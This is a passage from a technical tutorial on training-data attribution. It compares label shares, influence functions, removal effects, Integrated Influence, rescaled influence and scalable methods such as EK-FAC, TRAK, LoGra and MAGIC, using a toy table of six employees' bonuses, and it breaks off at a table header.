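The contribution ratio can't distinguish A, B and C because they have the same inputs. The shares put C and F far ahead of the other records. C also has the largest removal effect, but F ties for last with D and E because deleting it doesn't change the prediction. A and B each supply 0.55 of the prediction, yet deleting either one raises the prediction.

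### The label and the residual

In linear regression, the last three columns all start from the same label weight $w_i$:

$$\text{share} = w_i\,y_i, \qquad \text{influence estimate} = -w_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i), \qquad \text{removal effect} = -w_i\,(y_i - \hat y_{i,-i}).$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction for record $i$, and $\hat y_{i,-i}$ is the prediction for the same record after refitting without it. The share is the label weight times the whole label, while the influence estimate multiplies the same weight by only the residual, which is the difference between the label and the fitted prediction.

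C's label is 5, and its label weight is 3/11. Multiplying the weight by the label gives a share of 1.36. Multiplying it by the label's distance from the fitted prediction of 3 gives 0.545. The other five employees alone would predict 2.25 for C, and using the distance from that prediction gives 0.75, the exact removal effect. The minus signs reflect that deleting C takes its contribution away.

Deleting a record from a linear regression therefore has the same effect as changing its label to whatever the other records predict for it. Geertsema and Geertsema give an approximate version for models in general, in which deleting a record is like changing its label to the model's fitted value for it.

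This explains A and B. Their bonuses of 2 are positive and have positive weights, so they add to the prediction. But 2 is less than one would expect for night work from the other employees' records, so A and B also make the night coefficient lower than it would be without them.

F has a large share because its label of 7 has a weight of 2/11, but the other five records also predict exactly 7.

A removal effect of zero means only that deleting a record makes no difference while all the others are present. Deleting C lowers the prediction from 3 to 2.25, and then deleting F as well lowers it to 2. F's bonus supports a night coefficient of 3, but as long as C is in the table, the other records support the same value without F.

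The distinction also matters when someone corrects a label instead of deleting the record. If C's bonus should have been 2, correcting it lowers the prediction by 3/11 × 3 = 0.82. Deleting C would lower it by less, because the corrected record stays in the table and now lowers the coefficient, as A and B do.

Geertsema and Geertsema tested how much this matters for a neural network that predicts Californian house values. The dataset records every value above 500,000 dollars as 500,001, which affects 965 of its 20,640 neighbourhoods. They raised these capped labels by 5% to 50%, refitted the network and compared the changes in 5,160 predictions with two estimates of those changes. Estimates based on the network's sensitivity to each label had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates based on influence scores, which measure the effect of changing a record's weight rather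 than its label, reached at most 0.27.

As an example of this substitution, Geertsema and Geertsema cite Richardson and colleagues, who in 2023 ranked records by their influence on a fairness measure and then flipped the labels of the highest-ranked ones.

### Copies and groups

Adding an exact copy of C to the table raises the prediction for the new employee from 3 to 3.43. Deleting one copy then brings it back to 3, a change of −0.43. Deleting both instead lowers it to 2.25, a change of −1.18, which is considerably more than twice as large.

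| | Deleting one copy of C | Deleting both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.34 | −0.67 |
| Influence function corrected for leverage | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| Refitting | −0.43 | −1.18 |

As with the copied salary table, the leverage correction gives the exact effect of removing one copy. Adding the two copies' corrected effects underestimates the effect of removing both, because each effect is calculated with the other copy still in the data.

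Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give a formula for this gap in linear regression. If a table contains $c$ copies of a record, each with leverage $h$, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

Each copy of C has a leverage of 3/14, so the ratio is 2.75. The ratio grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1, which happens when the copies alone nearly determine some coefficient.

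In the original table, A and B are identical, and deleting either one raises the prediction by 0.375. Deleting both raises it by 1.2, the largest change that deleting any two of the six records can produce. The two records with the largest individual effects are C and either A or B. Deleting those two lowers the prediction by only 0.6, less than deleting C alone does, because their effects point in opposite directions.

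Hu and colleagues also describe a less obvious kind of cancellation. Deleting either of two records alone can raise the prediction, yet deleting both can raise it less than deleting only the stronger one. They prove that picking the top records from a fixed list can fail for both reasons, even if every individual effect on the list is exact.

Their remedy is to delete the top record, recompute all the scores and repeat. To find the two records in the bonus table that keep the prediction low, the method first deletes A. The recomputed effect of deleting B is then +0.825, more than double its earlier value. For the records that keep the prediction high, it selects C and then F, which originally scored zero. Hu and colleagues found that recomputing also helped on real datasets, though it takes more computation and only partly solves the problem.

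For a group chosen in advance, least squares has an exact formula that needs no search. If $S$ is the group, the change in the prediction is

$$-\,x_q^{\top}\big(X_{-S}^{\top}X_{-S}\big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}x_i\,e_i,$$

where $X_{-S}$ contains the inputs of the remaining records and $e_i$ is a record's residual before the deletion. The influence function uses the full matrix $X^{\top}X$ instead. For other models, the corresponding formula is called a *Newton step*, and it is an approximation that takes the Hessian of the remaining records. It requires a new inverse for every group, while influence functions can use one inverse for all of them.

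Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out when the Newton step's extra computation improves accuracy for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. When the number of parameters $d$ is much larger than the number of deleted records $k$, the influence function's error is roughly $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the Newton step's. With 1,000 parameters and 10 deleted records, that is about ten times. Their proof assumes that both $d$ and $k$ are small compared with the square root of the number of training records.

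These failures matter less when the summed individual scores still put groups in the right order, as they often do. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, for example by clustering similar records, with each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. For logistic regression, the rank correlation between the summed influence scores and the results of refitting was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the sums were usually too small.

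Rubinstein and Hopkins later offered an explanation in their paper on rescaled influence functions. If most records need a similar correction for leverage, leaving it out shrinks all the sums by about the same factor and preserves their order. They also found an exception on images of cats and dogs, where different ways of choosing the groups led to such different errors that the order was wrong. I would therefore trust summed scores to compare similar groups, but not to predict what deleting a group will do.

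Additive shares avoid the arithmetic problem because a group's share is defined as the sum of its members' shares. With the extra copy in the table, each copy of C contributes 1.07 to the prediction of 3.43, so the two copies have a combined share of exactly 2.14. Deleting both, however, changes the prediction by 1.18.

### Integrated Influence and the choice of baseline

If a share measures labels from zero and influence measures them from the fitted predictions, one could also measure them from somewhere else. Yang, Gu and Sun build a method on this idea in *Integrated Influence*. It starts from a *baseline dataset*, which has the same inputs as the training data but different labels $\bar y_i$. The labels then move gradually from their baseline values to their real ones:

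$$\rho_i(t) = t\,y_i + (1-t)\,\bar y_i, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At each point on this path, the method considers the model fitted to the current labels and asks how fast the loss on the query, $L_q$, changes as each label moves. A record's score adds up the part of the change that comes from its own label:

$$I(i) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L_q}{\partial \rho_i}\,\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

All the records' scores add up to the difference between the query's loss under the trained model and its loss under the baseline model, so each score is a share of that difference.

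The same construction works for the prediction itself. In linear regression, moving label $i$ by one unit changes the prediction by $w_i$ at every point on the path, so the integral is $w_i(y_i - \bar y_i)$. The next table applies three baselines to the six employees.

| Record | Every label is 0 | Every label is the average bonus, 4 | Labels are the model's own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.27 |
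| B | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.27 |
| C | 1.36 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| D | −0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Total before rounding | 3 | −0.27 | 0 |

The first column contains the ordinary shares. The last contains the influence estimates, with their signs reversed to show the effect of adding each label instead of deleting it.

Yang and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds generally for squared error. The influence function is their method when it takes a single step and uses the model's own predictions as baseline labels. A record that the model fits perfectly scores zero because it has the same label in both datasets.

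The last column sums to zero because refitting a least-squares model to its own predictions gives the same model, leaving no difference to divide among the records. More generally, the training gradients sum to zero at the minimum of an unpenalised loss, so the influence scores for any query also sum to zero and can't be percentages of the prediction.

Yang and colleagues consider this zero a flaw, because a perfectly fitted record next to the query gets no credit for a prediction that it and its neighbours jointly support. F also gets no credit for a prediction it helps support, although zero is still the correct value for the effect of deleting it.

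Their own baseline comes from *unlearning*. They adjust the trained model to raise its loss on the query, with a penalty for fitting the training data worse, and use the adjusted model's predictions as the baseline labels. In the bonus example, suppose the new employee's real bonus is above 3, so unlearning lowers the prediction, say to 2. The coefficients then become 2 and 4.33. Relative to this baseline, C contributes 0.82, D and E contribute 0.03 each, and A and B contribute nothing. F now receives some credit, 0.12. The contributions sum to 1, the difference between the two predictions.

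The choice of how far the unlearning goes, however, affects the sign of the scores as well as their size. A and B get negative scores if it stops at a prediction of 2.5 and positive scores if it continues to 1. The penalty strength therefore determines whether A appears to support or oppose the prediction.

For neural networks, the method approximates the path with a few intermediate datasets and trains the model for one pass over each. Yang and colleagues tested it on mislabelled images, a common benchmark for attribution methods. They took 1,000 images of handwritten digits, gave 10% of them a wrong label and trained a small network. They used each method to rank the images by self-influence, the estimated influence of a record on the model's loss on that same record. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen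 correct one. They repeated the test with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos.

| Method | AUC on handwritten digits | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Influence | 0.885 | 0.736 |
| Influence function | 0.869 | Ran out of memory |
| TRAK (influence with compressed gradients) | 0.866 | 0.728 |
| TracIn | 0.853 | 0.677 |

Integrated Influence had the highest AUC both times, but it beat the next best method by only 0.016 and 0.008. With 100 mislabelled images among 1,000, the standard error of an AUC near 0.88 is about 0.02. Comparing methods on the same images removes some of that noise, but the test still gives little reason to prefer Integrated Influence for finding wrong labels.

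The small gap isn't surprising, because this test gave each image its own baseline instead of using the unlearning baseline described above. Each baseline came from one gradient step that made the model slightly worse on that image. If the step is small, the baseline labels are close to the model's own predictions, and the method is close to the ordinary influence function.

An obvious and potentially serious objection to the whole approach is that the scores depend on a baseline that someone has to choose. In the table of six employees, C has the largest share when labels start from zero, F has the largest positive share when they start from the average, and F has none when they start from the model's predictions. Yang and colleagues use different baselines for different tasks. They start from a model that is less likely to classify an ambiguous digit as a 4 when looking for training images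 that support that reading, and from one that is more likely to do so when looking for images that oppose it.

Their defence is that a question such as "why this answer instead of that one?" needs a reference point, and that other methods rely on one implicitly. I think this is right, and the result about influence functions supports it. A baseline is useful when it represents an alternative that someone cares about, such as a salary table in which men and women with the same experience earn the same. The unlearning baseline is harder to defend this way because its distance from the trained model depends on a penalty strength with no obvious correct value.

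### Rescaled influence scores

Raw influence scores are awkward to compare, so researchers often rescale them. None of the usual methods turns the scores into parts of a prediction, though the results can look like shares.

The simplest method is to compute z-scores by subtracting the average score for a query and dividing by the standard deviation. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) does this separately for each validation example, which puts scores for different examples on the same scale. In the bonus table, C gets −2, A and B get +1, and the others get 0. The ranking for a single query stays the same. The scores always add up to zero, so they can't be fractions of a total.

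Dividing each score by the sum of the absolute scores would give 50% for C, 25% each for A and B, and 0% for F, even though F's label supplies 42% of the prediction. These are percentages of the total estimated movement from deleting the records one by one.

Other methods rescale each record by a different factor, which changes the ranking. Records that the model already predicts confidently have small gradients, so they always look unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the *low-loss penalty*. To correct it, *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) rescales every gradient to length 1 before computing influence, so the score depends only on the gradients' directions.

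Scaling gradients to unit length can be very useful for retrieval. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found this critical when searching a language model's training text, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages with large gradients often ranked highest.

Scaling gradients to unit length also discards information that a removal estimate needs. C's residual is twice the size of A's, but the two get scores of the same size. F's gradient is zero and has no direction, so its score is undefined. If F's bonus were 7.01 instead of 7, its score would be nearly half the size of C's, and if the bonus were 6.99, the score would be the same size with the opposite sign. Deleting F would have almost no effect in either case.

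In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) point out that the records with the highest influence are often outliers or mislabelled, and that the same few appear for many different queries. Their method, relative influence, ranks records by how much reweighting each one could change the query's loss if the model were allowed to change only by a fixed small amount. A record that changes the whole model a lot reaches this limit with only a little reweighting.

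They measure the change to the model in two ways. Write $\mathcal I_{q,i}$ for the influence of record $i$ on the query's loss, $\mathcal I_{i,i}$ for its self-influence and $g_i$ for its gradient. The two versions are

$$\frac{\mathcal I_{q,i}}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathcal I_{q,i}}{\sqrt{\mathcal I_{i,i}}}.$$

The first limits how far the parameters may move. The second limits the expected squared change in the losses.

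*TICDA* (2026) derives that self-influence in ridge regression, which is linear least squares with a penalty on squared coefficients, equals the leverage times the squared residual. Its square root is therefore proportional to the size of the residual. The influence on the query is proportional to the residual itself, so dividing it by that square root cancels the residual except for its sign. A, B and C again get scores of the same size, and F again gets 0/0.

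Barshan and colleagues compared the methods on a logistic regression for handwritten digits, using each method to find the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Ordinary influence returned only 2,704 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.17. The second version of relative influence returned 8,776 different images, with an average probability of 0.94. They then deleted the top image for each of 100 test images and retrained. Deleting the images chosen by relative influence changed the test image's loss about 80% as much as deleting those chosen by ordinary influence, but changed the training losses overall less than a tenth as much.

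Relative influence may explain predictions better than ordinary influence, as an example with text shows. A network that predicts the origin of surnames classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. To explain this, ordinary influence selected Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi", while relative influence selected Russian names ending in "kov".

Someone cleaning a dataset may prefer the first list, since it contains the network's mistakes. Barshan and colleagues agree that high-loss records can be the ones a person needs to debug a model. In the bonus table, ordinary influence singles out C, the one night worker with an unusually high bonus, while relative influence puts it level with A and B.

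### Matching the score to the question

The last column of this table gives the answers for the six employees and the prediction of 3.

| Question | Score | Records that come first |
|---|---|---|
| Who meets the condition of the night rule? | Firing strength | A, B, C and F |
| For whom does the night rule make up most of the model's prediction? | Contribution ratio | A, B and C |
| Which recorded bonuses add up to this prediction? | Label weight × label | C, closely followed by F |
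| Whose bonus would change the prediction most if someone corrected it by 1,000 dollars? | Label weight | A, B and C |
| Which single record would change the prediction most if someone deleted it? | Removal effect, or an influence estimate of it | C |
| Which two records would change it most if someone deleted both? | Refitting without each pair | A and B |
| Which labels account for the difference from a stated alternative dataset? | Integrated Influence | Depends on the alternative |
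| Which records affect this query strongly compared with their effect on the whole model? | Relative influence | A, B and C |

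## Computing influence for large models

The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter, so it has four entries for the salary line and 10¹⁸ for a language model with one billion parameters. At four bytes each, the language model's entries take up four million terabytes. Inverting its Hessian directly takes roughly 10²⁷ operations, or about 30,000 years on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ per second.

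The formula also needs a gradient for every training record. Each gradient has one billion entries and takes 4 gigabytes. Computing the gradients for one million records is often feasible, since it takes about as much work as training on those records once. Storing them for later queries is usually impractical because it takes 4,000 terabytes.

We can save a great deal of computation by multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian first, then taking the dot product of the result with each record's gradient. This order requires one product with the inverse Hessian per query instead of one per record.

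### Avoiding the full Hessian

We only need the Hessian's product with a particular list of numbers $v$, which is the rate at which the training gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction $v$. Software can compute this *Hessian-vector product* by differentiating the dot product of the gradient and $v$, without building the matrix.

Influence needs $H^{-1}v$, however, so one has to work backwards. LiSSA, the algorithm Koh and Liang used for this, starts with $r_0 = v$ and repeats

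$$r_j = v + (I - \alpha H)\,r_{j-1},$$

where α is a small number. When $r$ stops changing, $\alpha H r = v$, so $\alpha r$ is the answer. For the salary line and the applicant with five years of experience, $v$ is (1, 5) and the answer is (0.25, 0.0625). With α = 0.02, getting within 1% of it takes about 350 rounds, because the loss curves 76 times as sharply in one direction as in another. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, neural networks often need thousands of rounds, each at least as costly as a gradient. Damping reduces the number of rounds.

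K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix that one can invert directly. It treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. K-FAC assumes that the two factors of the layer's gradient, its input $a$ and error signal $s$, vary independently, which reduces the block to two matrices with a million entries each: $A$, the average of $aa^{\top}$, and $S$, the average of $ss^{\top}$. If $V$ is the query gradient for this layer, arranged as a matrix with one row per output, then

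$$H_{\text{layer}}^{-1}V \approx S^{-1}\,V A^{-1}.$$

This ignores interactions between layers and any relationship between inputs and error signals. In a language model, a record's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per *token* (a word or piece of a word), and using the two matrices also assumes that the tokens are independent.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps the directions K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one separately, using gradients summed over all the tokens. It stores three numbers per weight for a layer with as many inputs as outputs, and 5.25 if one side is four times as large as the other. For the model with one billion parameters, this is 12 to 21 gigabytes.

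Both methods approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters. This matrix has no negative curvature, so adding damping always makes it invertible. EK-FAC fits its approximation once per model and reuses it for every query. Grosse's team found it about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster, but applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of a language model's parameters.

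Once the Hessian is manageable, computing the training gradients takes the most computation. Reading a full gradient from disk takes longer than computing it again, so the team processed many queries in one pass over the training records. To fit hundreds of query gradients in memory, they compressed each layer's part of the gradient to a rank-32 matrix, with negligible error in the scores.

### Storing smaller gradients

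Compressing the training gradients instead makes it possible to store them. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies each gradient $g$ by a random matrix $P$ with a few thousand rows. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so the influence score becomes

$$(Pg_q)^{\top}(PHP^{\top})^{-1}(Pg_i),$$

where $q$ is the query and $i$ a training record. TRAK estimates the small matrix in the middle from the projected training gradients. With 4,096 rows, a gradient shrinks from 4 gigabytes to 16 kilobytes.

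Projecting the gradients adds noise to their dot products. For two unrelated gradients, the error is typically 1/64 of the product of their lengths. Among one million unrelated records, the largest error is about five times that, or 8% of the product. Leaving curvature aside, a relevant record whose gradient has a cosine similarity below 0.08 with the query's can therefore rank below irrelevant ones.

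Storing the projection matrix $P$ would also take 16 terabytes of memory for one billion parameters and 4,096 rows. TRAK uses a custom GPU routine to avoid storing $P$, but it still has to compute each full gradient before projecting it. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) found in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that TRAK ran out of memory on billion-parameter models, even on 80-gigabyte GPUs.

LoGra projects the layer's input and error signal separately into two short lists, then takes their outer product, so it never has to compute the full gradient. If each list has 64 entries, the result has 4,096. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two projection matrices have 128,000 entries in total, compared with about four billion for an unrestricted projection to the same size.

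Choe and colleagues argue that the information lost in projection often matters little because damping already suppresses directions of low curvature. With damping $\lambda$, a direction with curvature $c$ keeps $c/(c+\lambda)$ of its undamped contribution to the score. This argument supports projecting onto the directions of highest curvature. But their large experiments used random projections, which had worked better on GPT-2, so the argument doesn't directly justify those results.

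For a model with eight billion parameters and one billion tokens of text, the stored LoGra gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. At the reported speeds, one A100 GPU would take about 59 hours to compute and store them, and less than two hours to score all the text for 256 queries. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU-hours. At their price of $4 per GPU-hour, EK-FAC would cost about $45,000, and LoGra would cost roughly $250 plus $75 a month for storage. But their EK-FAC run handled only four queries per pass, and the rank-32 compression that Grosse's team used would narrow the gap considerably.

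TrackStar, the method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combines several corrections:

1. It divides each gradient entry by that entry's typical size, which the training optimiser has already estimated.
2. It projects the result to 65,536 numbers.
3. It corrects for curvature with a matrix estimated from both training and query gradients. Including the queries reduces the weight of features they all share, such as the wording of a question template.
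4. It scales the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of two such lists. Because the lists are scaled to length 1, TrackStar can rank records but not estimate the effect of removing them. TrackStar could compare every one of 365 million passages with each query, using an index that took up 87 terabytes for a model with eight billion parameters. TRAK's rankings of sentences were almost useless when the candidates grew from 300 per query to 19.6 million, mainly because of its choice of output function and because it didn't scale the lists to length 1.

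The next table gives the storage each approach would need for one billion parameters and one million records, at four bytes per number. For LoGra, it assumes 200 layers.

| What one stores | Terabytes |
|---|---|
| Full Hessian | 4,000,000 |
| EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian, layers with equal inputs and outputs | 0.012 |
| Full gradients | 4,000 |
| LoGra gradients, 4,096 numbers per layer | 3.3 |
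| TrackStar gradients, 65,536 numbers per record | 0.26 |
| TRAK gradients, 4,096 numbers per record | 0.016 |

The simplest option is to drop the Hessian and compare gradients by their dot product or cosine similarity. For employee E and the applicant with no experience, the plain dot product had the wrong sign.

Leaving out the Hessian may also save less time than one would expect. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, timed both approaches on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using four H200 GPUs and LoGra-style compression. With records of 512 tokens, their software scored 299 per second using plain dot products and 174 using an EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian. At those rates, one million records take about 56 and 96 minutes. The Hessian adds much more time when its approximation isn't compressed. A competing library, Bergson, scored 58 records per second with dot products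 and only 1.9 with full-size K-FAC.

### Following the training run

All these methods work from the finished model. But a record affects the parameters at the step that uses it, and later steps can amplify or weaken that effect. With plain gradient descent, a small parameter change δ becomes $(I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta$ after the next step, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ is the Hessian for that step's batch. Multiplying δ by these factors for all the remaining steps gives the change in the final model, but TracIn leaves the factors out.

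MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to every training record's weight. It starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the final parameters and works backward through training. At each step, it loads the model's state and the batch, calculates how the weight of each record in the batch affected the query's loss, and passes the derivative back to the previous step. Using the weight derivatives to estimate the effect of deleting a record entirely is still a linear approximation.

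The reverse pass needs the model's state at every step. With the Adam optimiser, a state contains three numbers per parameter, or 12 gigabytes for one billion parameters. One pass over a million records in batches of 32 takes 31,250 steps, so storing every state would take 375 terabytes. For $T$ steps, MAGIC instead stores on the order of $\log T$ states and recomputes the others, which requires on the order of $T\log T$ recomputed steps. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that stores about $\sqrt{T}$ states, here 177 states or 2.1 terabytes, and needs computing time proportional to $T$.

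Every new query starts the reverse pass with a different derivative, so little of the computation can be reused. Ilyas and Engstrom put the computation at three to five training runs per query. For one query on a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. Further queries add little time to TRAK and EK-FAC, so MAGIC loses its advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. Several queries can share a reverse pass only if one wants to explain their sum or average. Quirke and colleagues used a shared pass to trace a model's average performance on a biosecurity test to individual training tokens.

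MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the records' weights, and many standard procedures don't. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides training into a few segments. It treats the curvature and each record's gradient as constant within each segment, so it misses any changes there. It needs only a few saved checkpoints, but each one needs its own curvature approximation.

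### Where trajectory methods go wrong

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested trajectory-based attribution methods by leaving a record out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run exactly. They distinguish two kinds of error. Some errors arise because the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used, and others come from the formula's approximations. Rounding and variation between GPU calculations add a small error that also affects retraining.

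The largest mismatch was in the optimiser, and In-Run Data Shapley has the same problem. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence, which tracks a record's effect on the optimiser's running averages as well as on the parameters. On GPT-2 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, this raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.37 to 0.73.

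The highlighted improvements range from 10% to over 300%, but a large percentage gain can still leave the correlation too low to be of much use. For one small image classifier, it rose by 500%, from 0.015 to 0.090.

AdamW-influence needs about three times the working memory and computation of the earlier formula. It can't use random projections because AdamW rescales each parameter separately and a projection mixes parameters together. Instead, it keeps a random subset of the parameters and averages the scores over several subsets.

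Once the formula matches the optimiser, most of the remaining error comes from treating a record's effect on the parameters as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps taken after the record is used. For a Llama model with about one billion parameters, lowering the learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.67. Scores are therefore more reliable for records used late in training than for those used at the beginning, so a ranking that mixes the two should be treated with caution.

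Deng and colleagues also give a formula that estimates the size of this error for each record without retraining. On two small image classifiers, its estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. The formula needs one extra Hessian-vector product per training step.

They recommend using a formula that matches the optimiser and replaying the recorded batches and learning rates. For choosing data during training, they recommend predicting a record's effect only a few steps ahead. In one test, predicting 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. Choosing data this way worked at least as well as scoring a completed run and retraining. They did not test models larger than the Llama model, and their analysis does not cover MAGIC.

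### Measured time and memory

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on one GPU with 183 gigabytes of memory and a 1-terabyte disk. They trained each model for 16 steps on 512 records of 128 tokens, then scored those records for 64 queries. Each cell gives the scoring time, the peak GPU memory, and the rank correlation between the scores and the effects measured by removing single records and repeating the training run.

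| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, ten subsets of 512 parameters per layer | 10 s, 8 GB, 0.68 | 51 s, 47 GB, 0.53 | 73 s, 136 GB, 0.44 |
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 1,137 s, 25 GB, 0.85 | Out of GPU memory | Out of GPU memory |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 15 s, 8 GB, 0.70 | 50 s, 47 GB, 0.42 | 126 s, 40 GB, 0.30 |
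| EK-FAC, full size | 17 s, 30 GB, 0.66 | 447 s, 96 GB, 0.43 | 3,444 s, 139 GB, 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 34 s, 8 GB, 0.52 | 289 s, 47 GB, 0.33 | 368 s, 56 GB, 0.37 |
| SOURCE | 846 s, 13 GB, 0.77 | 28,026 s, 64 GB, 0.28 | Out of disk space |
| MAGIC | 1,265 s, 24 GB, 0.83 | Out of GPU memory | Out of GPU memory |

The correlations probably overstate how well the trajectory methods work, because sixteen steps with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵ are close to the conditions under which Deng and colleagues found the smallest errors.

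Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method that comes closest to differentiating through the whole training run within the available compute. Their test on GPT-2 supports this. When they removed random groups of records and retrained, the results had rank correlations with the summed scores of 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The advice fails for the Qwen model in the table, where SOURCE took almost eight hours and did worse than TrackStar, which took less than five minutes. I would test a method that needs little compute on a small number of retrained models before trying a more elaborate one.

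The choice of method often depends on which files are available. MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from training, but developers of open models frequently release only the final parameters. An outsider can then apply these methods only to their own further training, called *fine-tuning*. A common way to reduce the computing resources this takes is LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. Gradients computed only for those matrices can have orders of magnitude fewer entries, but the resulting scores don't measure the influence of the original training data.

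### Choosing software

Bergson includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. It can store gradients for later queries, or score records as it reads them and keep only the scores. Storing gradients makes sense when many queries will follow. Scoring immediately needs little disk space and no compression, but each new query requires another pass over the records.

The dattri-LLM library can collect gradients from an existing training program without changes to its training loop. It also reduces computation without further approximation. For each layer, it can either build the gradient or keep the inputs and error signals that determine it, and it estimates which option needs fewer operations. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the inputs and error signals take less space than the gradient when the text is shorter than 500 tokens.

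Two older libraries have narrower purposes. Kronfluence computes K-FAC and EK-FAC influence, and LogIX accompanies LoGra. In Liu and colleagues' tests, K-FAC on a model with three billion parameters needed 8 gigabytes of GPU memory with LogIX, 13 with dattri-LLM, 62 with Kronfluence and 91 with Bergson. LogIX and dattri-LLM compressed the gradients, while Kronfluence and Bergson used full-size curvature matrices, so the differences in memory use come from the calculations as well as the software.

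With four H200 GPUs, dattri-LLM could also run EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters. It scored 5.6 records per second, so one million records would take about 50 hours.

### Scoring only some of the records

If scoring every training record would take too much compute, one can score a random sample. A sample can reveal widespread patterns. For example, if 500 of one million records share an error, a 1% sample contains about five of them. Sampling is a poor way to find the most influential record, which has only a 1% chance of being included. On average, the most influential record in such a sample ranks about 100th overall. Choe and colleagues used a random sample of one billion tokens and suggest that missing records may explain some of their irrelevant results.

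Another shortcut is to select promising records with a faster method and compute influence only for those. For some queries, Grosse's team first chose the 10,000 training passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This can find a rare passage that a random sample would miss, if the passage uses similar words. But it excludes passages that are related in meaning but share few words with the query, which were among those the team most wanted to find. It also makes queries hard to compare, since two queries may have different influential passages only because the word search returned different candidates.

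TrackStar's results give some idea of how much a word search can miss. The queries were facts linking two names, such as a person and a city. For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in the training text, about a fifth of the ten highest-scoring passages per query neither stated the fact nor contained any part of either name. Some of these passages were irrelevant, so missing them would not matter.

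A filter can instead select records that the model represents similarly to the query. This does not depend on exact words, but it can still exclude influential records that the model represents differently. One can check any such filter by also scoring a random sample of the records it rejected. If some of them score as high as the selected records, the filter is too narrow.

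## Do high scores point to the right records?

A method that is fast enough for a large model can still rank the wrong records first. Researchers check the rankings in two main ways. One is to retrain the model on different subsets of the data and see whether the scores predict the retrained models' outputs. The other is to take records known to contain a fact or a pattern and see whether they rank highest.

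### Predicting the outputs of retrained models

The standard test of the first kind is the *linear datamodeling score*, which Sung Min Park and colleagues used to evaluate TRAK. The tester draws $m$ random subsets of the training data, $S_1$ to $S_m$, each typically containing half the records, and trains a model on each. Let $f(S_j)$ be the output for the query after training on subset $S_j$, and let $\tau_i$ be the score of record $i$, with a positive sign if the record's presence should raise the output. The linear datamodeling score is

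$$\rho\Big(\big[f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)\big],\ \Big[\sum_{i\in S_1}\tau_i,\dots,\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\Big]\Big),$$

where ρ is the rank correlation. It is 1 if the summed scores put all the retrained models in the right order.

The table of six bonuses is small enough to try all 20 subsets of three employees. Each subset gives a prediction for the new employee who works nights. The influence estimates have their signs reversed here so that they describe the effect of including a record.

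| Records in the subset | Prediction after refitting | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of shares | Sum of contribution ratios (night rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
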